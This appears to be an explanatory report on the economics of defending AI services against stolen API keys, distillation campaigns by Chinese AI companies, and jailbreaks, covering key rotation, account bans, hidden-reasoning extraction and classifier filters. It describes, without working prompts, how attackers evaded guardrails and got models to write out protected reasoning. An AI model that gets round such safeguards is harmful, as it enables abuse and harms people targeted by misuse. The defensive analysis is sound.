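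In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that the network depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members began guessing at one another's identities and blaming each other, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. That February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) said the company was naming the main developers to stop them and deter others. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) listed the four: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft also identified two developers in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

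Because of the suit, the network lost a website and its members lost their anonymity, which is a real penalty for people who sell to strangers. The suit did little to reduce the supply of exposed keys, and anyone else could use them to start a similar business. Microsoft's unit for such cases describes disruption as "often continuous, not one-and-done" because criminals adapt and rebuild, though Microsoft argues that each rebuilding costs them money and adds to their risk. Criminal penalties might deter more strongly, but a company cannot impose them by itself.

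### A game played blind

A customer who can't tell whether a thief has a key can still change it on a schedule. The thief doesn't know the schedule and learns of a change only when the old key fails. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest modeled this situation as a game called FlipIt. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) recounts that the game came out of the research laboratory of RSA, a security company, in 2012, after an intrusion into RSA.

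Two players compete for one resource, such as a working key. Either can pay a fixed cost at any moment to "flip" the resource, which gives that player control and a steady income until the other flips it back. Neither sees the other's flips, so a player learns who held the resource only by flipping it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later extension of the game, also states that no player can control only part of the resource.

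In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals. Suppose the owner changes the key every T days and the thief steals it less often. On average, a theft falls halfway between two changes, so the thief has a working key for T/2 days. If the thief makes v dollars a day from the key and spends c dollars to steal it, the average profit per theft is vT/2 − c. Stealing loses money when T is less than 2c/v.

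For example, a key that earns a reseller $500 a day and takes $500 of effort to steal is no longer worth stealing if the owner changes it every two days. If AI agents cut the cost of the theft to $5, the owner has to change the key every 29 minutes to get the same result.

When each side adjusts to the other, the one whose moves cost less, relative to what a day of control is worth to it, comes out ahead. If the owner's relative cost is half the thief's, the owner controls the key 75% of the time and spends a quarter of the key's value on changing it, while the thief only breaks even. If the thief's relative cost is half the owner's, the thief controls the key 75% of the time, and the owner spends as much on changes as the remaining 25% is worth. Cheap harvesting by agents pushes owners towards this second outcome unless they can make their own changes cheaper too.

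The changes should also come at even intervals. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that a fixed interval is the defender's best response to attacks at independent random times. Suppose an owner alternates between intervals of one day and three days, which average two days. A random theft is three times as likely to fall in the long interval, so the thief has an average of 1.25 days before the next change. If the owner made a change every two days, the thief would have an average of one day.

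FlipIt assumes that changing a key always restores control, which isn't always true in real systems. An intruder may have used the old key to create new keys and accounts, which keep working after the original is changed. After the poisoning of Microsoft's toolkit, StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught it, warned that replacing stored keys would not cancel identity tokens (temporary passes) that cloud services had already issued. The game also assumes that control yields value at a steady rate. That describes stolen computing well, but the agent in Microsoft's five-minute case was copying data, which changing the key later can't recover.

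### Change keys faster, or cap the spending?

A thief who steals a key with a spending cap controls only a small part of the account, whereas in FlipIt control is all or nothing. An example with invented figures shows how much a cap can be worth.

A company's key leaks four times a year, at random times. Each change of key costs $200, mostly in staff time, because someone has to find every program that uses the key and make sure that none of them breaks. A thief with the key runs up $10,000 a day until the next change. If the company changes the key every T days, it makes 365/T changes a year, which cost $73,000/T. Each of the four thefts lasts T/2 days on average, so abuse costs $20,000 × T. The total is:

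yearly cost = $73,000/T + $20,000 × T

The total cost is lowest when its two parts are equal, at a T of about 1.9 days. The company then spends about $38,000 on changes and loses about $38,000 to thieves, or $76,000 in all. If a cap holds the abuse to $500 a day, the second part shrinks to $1,000 × T, the best interval becomes 8.5 days, and the total falls to about $17,000.

| Policy | Key changes | Cost of changes | Cost of abuse | Yearly total |
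|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, monthly changes | Every 30 days | $2,400 | $600,000 | $602,400 |
| No cap, best schedule | Every 1.9 days | $38,000 | $38,000 | $76,000 |
| $500 cap, best schedule | Every 8.5 days | $8,500 | $8,500 | $17,000 |
| No cap, but a change costs only $10 | Every 10 hours | $8,500 | $8,500 | $17,000 |
| No cap, alarm ends each theft in six hours | After each theft | $800 | $10,000 | $10,800 |
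| $500 cap and the same alarm | After each theft | $800 | $500 | $1,300 |

With the best schedule, the yearly cost is proportional to the square root of the product of the cost of a key change, the number of thefts and the daily loss. Cutting any one of these to a twentieth therefore saves the same amount. The cap is the better choice here because it is an easy way to make a twentyfold cut, whereas changing keys more often than every 1.9 days would only raise the total cost.

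Automation can also make frequent key changes worthwhile by making each one cheaper. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that makes software development tools, told Help Net Security that the keys used by automatic build systems should expire within the hour. In this example, hourly changes are the best choice if each costs about ten cents, and the yearly total is then only about $1,700. The table leaves out the cost of building the automation, and older programs may not work with it.

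The alarm rows also leave out the cost of the alarm. A decoy key that no real program uses is a cheap alarm, since any attempt to use it must come from an intruder. But it gives no warning if the thief finds only the real key, and a thief using a real key can look like an ordinary program. A cap helps here too, because a key that suddenly reaches its daily limit is a reason to investigate.

Caps can hurt the owner, because the service stops once a thief has used up the day's allowance. If a day without the service costs $3,000, each day of abuse costs $3,500 instead of $500, and the lowest possible yearly total is about $45,000. The cap is worthwhile as long as a day's stoppage costs less than $9,500. Above that, paying the thief's bill is cheaper. Giving each program its own key and cap limits the damage to one program.

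A cap on one key also moves the abuse to other keys. In its 25 November analysis of ARTEX, Microsoft described how the program switches to another key when one runs out of allowance, the Japanese site @IT reported. The owner with the cap still benefits, and widespread caps would also hurt the thieves, who would need twenty keys capped at $500 a day each to get as much computing as one uncapped key now gives them. If a cap cut the earnings of the reseller in the FlipIt example from $500 to $25 a day, changing the key every nine and a half hours, instead of every 29 minutes, would be enough to make stealing it for $5 unprofitable.

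### Card fraud as a budgeted cost

Banks have faced a similar loss for decades. Card numbers leak all the time, yet a card usually keeps the same number for years. Banks limit spending, check each purchase for signs of fraud, and replace a card when something looks wrong. They expect some fraud to get through and budget for it. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, put worldwide card fraud in 2023 at about $34 billion, or between six and seven cents for every $100 spent.

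A bank could reduce fraud by refusing more purchases, but it would lose income on the honest ones it refused. Suppose fraud costs the bank 7 cents per $100 of purchases, and it earns $1.50 on the same $100. A stricter filter that halves fraud saves 3.5 cents. If the filter wrongly refuses one honest purchase in 100, the bank loses 1.5 cents of income, so the filter is worth having. If it refuses one in 30, the bank loses 5 cents and does better to accept the fraud.

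The law gives banks a strong reason to make these calculations. In the United States a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, so the bank or the shop bears nearly all the loss. The bank can also see patterns across millions of cards. The owner of a stolen AI key initially owes the full charge. If AI providers bore more of the loss, they would have more reason to set low caps by default and watch for sudden jumps in use. They might object that customers leak the keys, and that customers who never had to pay would be less careful with their keys.

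Budgeting for theft is harder to justify when the thief's gains pay for more theft, as they did in the campaign Amazon found. Theft can also harm people who have no account. Storm-2139's customers made sexual images of real people, and $500 of computing a day is enough to make a great many. A provider can reasonably write off that much money, but it still has to check what the thief is making.

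## Distillation campaigns against Claude and GPT

A company that distils a rival's model wants millions of its answers, whereas Storm-2139's customers wanted images. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model, Claude. It had counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

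### From three companies to seven

These counts are only a rough guide to what each company gained. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly collected examples of Claude writing code and operating other software. DeepSeek's smaller campaign included asking Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many answers and learns from the score each one gets, so even a modest number of exchanges may be very useful.

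None of the three could buy Claude openly, because Anthropic does not sell it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic was already watching that campaign, and MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training.

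*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) expanded the list to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times February's total for three firms. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies apparently shared suppliers.

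According to Anthropic, Moonshot got realistic questions for free by forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude. It showed the customers Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did something similar with customers who reached its models through certain coding tools, and Anthropic counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July.

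This exposed the Chinese companies' customers' data to an American firm. One person, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu to what looked like Kimi. A DeepSeek user sent working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that an American company doing this would face "a large privacy scandal", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Customers who learn of the exposure may leave, which would cost the Chinese companies revenue at no expense to the providers whose models they distill.

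### OpenAI's July campaign and the joint advisory

In the same summer, OpenAI faced a different kind of campaign. The operators sought its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes while working and that the provider hides from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July, then jumped to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. By then it had linked similar requests to more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

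OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but said it did not know whether one actor was behind all of them. It also said the attempts were not necessarily successful. The 16,000 requests averaged only about four per user, so no single account stood out by volume. OpenAI found the campaign through wording the requests shared.

On 8 September the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed these accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model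 at the time, to train Kimi K3. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

The advisory has weaknesses. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so part of the list cannot be right as written. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without direct evidence.

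### Denials, and the claim that everyone does it

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and in September it declined to comment on Anthropic's report. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures, and the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House version of them "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported.

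In August, researchers from universities, a security company and an AI safety institute tried to test for distillation from the outside. They gave several models the opening words of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 90 questions, to see how each would continue. Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar ways, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, while a DeepSeek model showed no such likeness to Claude. The researchers said that similarity "cannot causally establish distillation". The DeepSeek result doesn't rule out distillation by DeepSeek either, because a company can train on a rival's final answers without copying the style of its reasoning.

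A better argument for the Chinese companies is that distillation is common across the industry. Developers routinely distil their own models, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists other accepted cases, such as the Allen Institute for AI's use of distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. Some American companies have used competitors' output too. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help generate early training data. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as part of how open models develop. Anthropic's own record is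 also awkward, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026).

The law does not clearly protect providers against distillation. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, told the US Senate that providers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had found a breach of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract (Toner 2026). The Institute for Law & AI argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because a distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and that copyright does not cover what the distiller does obtain.

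This is a good answer to the claim that distillation is wrong in itself, but it does not excuse false identities, stolen cards or sending customers' data to another company without telling them. The evidence of that conduct is also much stronger than the evidence of how much the copies gained from distillation. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but nobody outside the accused companies can measure what share of Kimi's or Qwen's ability came from Claude.

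### What a banned account costs

Whatever the rights and wrongs, the provider has to decide what to spend on stopping it. Bans are the oldest defence, and simple arithmetic shows how far they go. A distiller spreads the price of each account over the exchanges it gets before the ban:

account cost per exchange = price of an account ÷ exchanges before the ban

February's 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. The price of the accounts is unknown, but at an assumed $20 each they would have added $480,000 to the cost of the campaigns, or 3 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had caught every account ten times sooner, after about 67 exchanges, collecting the same data would have taken 240,000 accounts, which would have added $4.8 million, or 30 cents per exchange.

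Anthropic's September figures allow the same sum for other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost at $20 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | 3 cents |
| Alibaba, one peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 2.3 cents |
| Zhipu (Z.AI), ten days | 770,000 | 273 | 2,800 | 0.7 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 7.5 cents |
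| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 36 cents |

The exchanges and accounts in a row may not match exactly. Moonshot probably paid less than its high figure suggests, because its accounts belonged to a proxy network that probably served other customers too and charged Moonshot only part of the cost. Accounts that criminals open with stolen cards may cost much less than $20.

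At 30 cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $45 million, compared with $4.5 million at 3 cents. A small company might give up at that price. A large one might pay it, since GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but more likely it would buy fewer exchanges and keep the most useful ones. That would still help the provider, because a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

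Catching accounts ten times sooner is hard, though. At the pace of Alibaba's peak day, an account reaches 67 exchanges in under two hours, and a programmer working with an AI assistant may send as many in an afternoon. With less data on each account, a detector will flag more honest customers.

Operators also replace banned accounts quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a reselling platform that served biology researchers, and its operator was back within days. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week to prevent distillation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Replacing 10,000 accounts a week at $20 each would cost operators about $10 million a year in total. That makes distillation more expensive, but at current prices it probably doesn't deter it.

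### Telling a distiller from a busy customer

A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any office worker might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send close variations of it tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts in the February campaign also coordinated their activity and shared payment methods.

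The agencies recommend looking for accounts that are never idle and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds sudden changes in an account's identifying information. Subscriptions have a fixed monthly fee, so a distiller pays less per answer by using one to the limit, which is one reason this pattern is so common.

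Distillers can hide most of these signs with some extra effort. They strip identifying details from requests and spread them across direct accounts, cloud companies and services that resell several providers' models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can remove a whole network at once.

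How a provider responds to flagged accounts matters as much as the detector that flags them. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 200, so it flags 21,600 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers. If each honest customer pays $20 a month, banning every flagged account would cost the provider about $12 million a year in lost sales.

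The provider could instead ask them to prove their identity. If one honest customer in ten gives up at that point, it loses about $1.2 million a year. Anthropic similarly may ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most.

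Identity checks make accounts more expensive, which raises a distiller's cost per exchange, as faster bans do. If an account with a convincing identity costs $200 instead of $20, a distiller who gets 667 exchanges from it pays 30 cents for each. If the provider also bans the account after 67 exchanges, each one costs $3, and February's 16 million exchanges would have cost $48 million in accounts alone. A provider that makes moderate progress on both identity checks and detection will usually do better than one that tries to perfect its detector.

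### Hiding the reasoning

Bans limit how many answers a distiller gets, and providers can also limit how much a model can learn from each one. A final answer may be a single line of code, while the reasoning behind it can run to pages and contain the method. That makes the reasoning especially valuable as training data, according to OpenAI's November 2026 note *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and keep the full version encrypted.

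The attackers in these campaigns got models to write out their hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption. The researchers who tested Kimi K3 found in early July that they could do this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After they reported the problem and the companies responded, the same attacks stopped working. Anthropic described one company that tried over 12,000 extraction requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

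OpenAI tested its new defences with automated attackers, run by six different models, that adapted to what they saw. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. The success rate for recovering reasoning from the request in progress fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reported.

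At an assumed 3 cents an attempt, the change raised the cost of a successful extraction by the easier route from about 6 cents to about $3.30. The easier route is now the request in progress, and a distiller who wanted a million traces that way would need about 111 million attempts, nearly three quarters of the total that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in three months.

That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance. If one technique in 500 worked every time and the rest never did, the average would also be 0.2%, but a distiller who found the right technique would pay 3 cents a trace. OpenAI's attackers could adapt, so they are less likely to have missed such a technique, but a real campaign has months to search. The defence therefore needs repairs that block whole groups of techniques. OpenAI made one by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it.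 If anyone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read it.

These defences also make things harder for honest developers and users. Anthropic's version, introduced with Fable 5.1, stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Developers of legitimate programs that edit a conversation as it goes along, for instance to shorten it, may have to redesign them. Users who want to check how a model reached its answer can see only a summary. OpenAI also has to pay for classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, including the data it passes to other tools.

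### What the hidden reasoning is worth

OpenAI also studied how much a copier loses without the reasoning. It trained two versions of one pretrained model, the student, on the work of a stronger model, the teacher, on programming and defensive security tasks. One version's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning. The other's included only what an ordinary user would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. OpenAI then compared the two versions on tests of cybersecurity skill.

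After this first round of training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning generally did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student that had seen the exact reasoning was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the student that had seen only summaries did better.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can still limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the result only partly supports this. The agencies say that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax all used American models' output to improve their reinforcement learning, so the students with extra training are the more realistic comparison. For these companies, hidden reasoning seems to matter mainly on tasks where they can let the copy work for a long time. Those may well be the most dangerous tasks, since finding a new way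 into a well-defended network takes sustained work. But a drop in successful extraction from 54.0% to 0.2% does not mean a similar drop in what a rival can learn.

Anthropic's own research also found that distillation could bring large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the September campaigns collected. A distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects.

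### Worse answers for suspects

A distiller whose account is banned knows to open a new one. The agencies' advisory recommends altering the answers that suspected distillers get, without telling them. Providers could reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, reach the correct result by a different path each time, or pass the requests to a weaker model. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this approach the most striking of the recommendations.

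If the provider worsens a distiller's answers secretly, the distiller keeps paying for them and may train a model on them before it finds out. But the same advisory reports that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. They can send the same question through several accounts and compare the answers, and they have good reason to now that the agencies have made this defence public. Checking costs them money, and discarding doubtful data costs more, so the defence can still help against a distiller who suspects it.

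Researchers have tried a more refined version that changes the reasoning a model shows, so that a student model learns little from it while the teacher's own answers stay good. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) call this poisoning the traces. Early tests made it look stronger than it is. *The Distillation Game* (May 2026) compared students that trained on the altered output with students that also adapted to the defence. On two sets of mathematics problems, the adaptive students recovered much more of the teacher's ability. Against them, a cheap defence worked almost as well as the expensive ones, and the paper concludes that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

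The larger problem is that honest customers get flagged too. In the invented example above, they held 70% of the flagged accounts. A customer who has to show a passport knows that something is wrong and can fix it, but one who silently gets a weaker model still pays full price, blames the product and has nothing to appeal. SecureWorld noted that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change, but that requires knowing who they are, and a researcher who sends thousands of similar test questions from a new account looks a lot like a distiller.

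A second, independent test makes the mistakes rare enough to accept. If it confirms 80% of the flagged distillers and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 flagged honest customers, the provider would alter the answers of about 17,300 distillers and 50 honest customers. These figures support reserving the strongest measures for confirmed cases, as the agencies do. Without such a test, the provider would do better to use a long list of suspects for identity checks.

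### Refusing to sell in China

Anthropic's refusal to sell in China, which it attributes to national security, is a form of relocation. The direct cost is the income from a large market, which nobody outside the company can estimate well.

The refusal created a market for ways around it. Proxy services, known as "transfer stations", sell Chinese users access at a fraction of the official price. Their number is uncertain. Markovic (2026) gives 80,000 in the title, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but also gives a figure of just over 10,800. Many of their customers presumably want ordinary help with code or email, and distillers can hide their own requests among these.

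If Anthropic sold directly to Chinese customers, it would know more of them by name and the transfer stations would have less business. But distillers could then buy accounts openly and would have to hide only their purpose, and Anthropic would give up its wider aim of keeping its models out of the Chinese state's hands. On balance, refusing to sell to Chinese customers makes distillation more expensive but comes nowhere near stopping it. It is a weak defence if distillation is the only concern, so a provider should judge it mainly on its other purposes.

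### Where distillers go next

In the September report, Anthropic described an attempt by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, to copy Fable's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable has stronger cyber safeguards than other Claude models, and these spoiled the results enough that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu then did most of its distilling from the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade that model's answers.

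Displacement limits what one provider can achieve alone. In a second invented example, a distiller values each exchange with provider A at 50 cents and each exchange with provider B, whose model is slightly worse, at 40 cents. An exchange with either provider costs 13 cents, 10 for usage and 3 for the account, so the distiller chooses A and gains 37 cents per exchange.

If A raises the account cost to 30 cents, the distiller pays 40 cents per exchange there and gains only 10. It moves to B, where it gains 27 cents. A has protected itself, but the distiller has lost only about a quarter of its profit, and A soon faces a competitor trained on B's model. If B does the same, the distiller can gain nothing from B and only 10 cents from A, so moderate defences at both do far more than a strong defence at one.

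Providers have reason to share information about distillation because some networks serve several Chinese companies at once, so shutting down one network can interrupt several campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic both pass technical signs of distillation to other providers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share the government's information and help companies coordinate, ASIS International reported. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese AI companies much. SecureWorld observed that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for sharing on the scale the agencies want, and that the agencies did not say who should run one or what legal protection it would need. Sharing could also spread mistakes, since an honest customer wrongly listed by one provider might lose access to all of them.

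Older models and models hosted by partners need the same protection as the newest product. Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 partly from other Anthropic models. OpenAI is extending some of its new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and it wants its models to have the same protections on other companies' platforms as on its own service.

Better account checks do little against the trade in conversation logs. Some proxy services save what their users and the models write, without the users' consent, and sell it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on exchanges with Claude bought from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services. The buyer needs no account, and the seller can sell the same log to several companies. By the time a provider bans the account that produced a log, the log may already be for sale.

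Logs are inferior in two ways. A buyer can't target its own model's weaknesses, because other people chose the questions. Logs also contain only what an ordinary user saw, so they exclude protected reasoning unless someone manages to extract it. In OpenAI's study, however, the student model trained on this kind of material outperformed the other student at most compute levels after further training.

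MiniMax seems to run its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. Anthropic believes the service's purpose is to collect the exchanges for training. If so, the prompts come from ordinary customers, and a detector that looks for a distiller's prompts will miss them. Anthropic can still detect the resale and close the accounts, so it is again left paying for faster bans.

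## Jailbreaks: filtering every request or restricting access

A jailbreaker may need only a few dozen answers, while a distiller needs millions, so the provider has much less activity to notice. The harm may also fall on people who have never used the model. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyberattack test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months building the network, which had no human defenders, and the usual safeguards were off.

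OpenAI sells the same model to the public with the safeguards on. A provider in this position can filter everyone's requests, reserve the dangerous abilities for vetted customers, or do both.

### How a filter works

Models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can get around those refusals. Providers therefore add classifiers. One reads the request before the model answers, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

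*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of its classifiers. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing what to allow (explaining school chemistry, for example) and what to block (obtaining restricted chemicals). A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and trains the classifiers again.

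Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a subject. Anthropic estimates that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version. Compared with the model without classifiers, it raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It refused over 95% of automated attacks, up from 14%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points describe different filters, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the performance of one.

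### Checking in stages

A provider can avoid most of the computing used for checks by running a careful check only on requests that a simpler one flags as suspicious. Suppose the careful check takes 20% as much computing as running the model, so using it on every request adds 20%. If a simpler check that takes 0.5% screens every request and flags 2% of them for the careful check, the two together add 0.5% + 2% × 20% = 0.9%.

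The screen can flag requests liberally, because a false alarm uses only a little extra computing and the customer never notices. It must miss few hostile requests, though, because the careful check examines only what the screen flags. If the screen flags 98% of hostile requests and the careful check catches 97% of those, the whole filter catches about 95%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's filter along these lines in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This was safer but cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

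The final version screens with a "probe", a simple formula applied to the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

| Anthropic's filter | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious holes found | Attempts by testers |
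|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An attack counts as a serious hole if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges ends in a refusal.

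The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older filter's cost, not of the model's running cost. If the older filter raised the running cost by 23.7%, as in 2025, the newest raises it by about 0.8%, close to the 0.9% in the example. This conversion is rough because the older filter in the table is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

The reduction in computing is the firmest result. Wrongful refusals fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests, because it uses the 2025 rate of 0.38%, while the rebuilt older filter's rate was only 0.073%. Safety probably improved, but the evidence is less firm. Testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. At the older filter's rate they would have found about four on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

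Filters also make the attacks that still get through less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two workarounds for the older filter on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one workaround and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a better workaround might reduce accuracy less.

### How long a jailbreak takes

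AISI has a red team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its leader, Davies (2025), reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break a leading model had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The improvement was uneven, since the safeguards on biological weapons took five hours to break and those on other harmful content took ten minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

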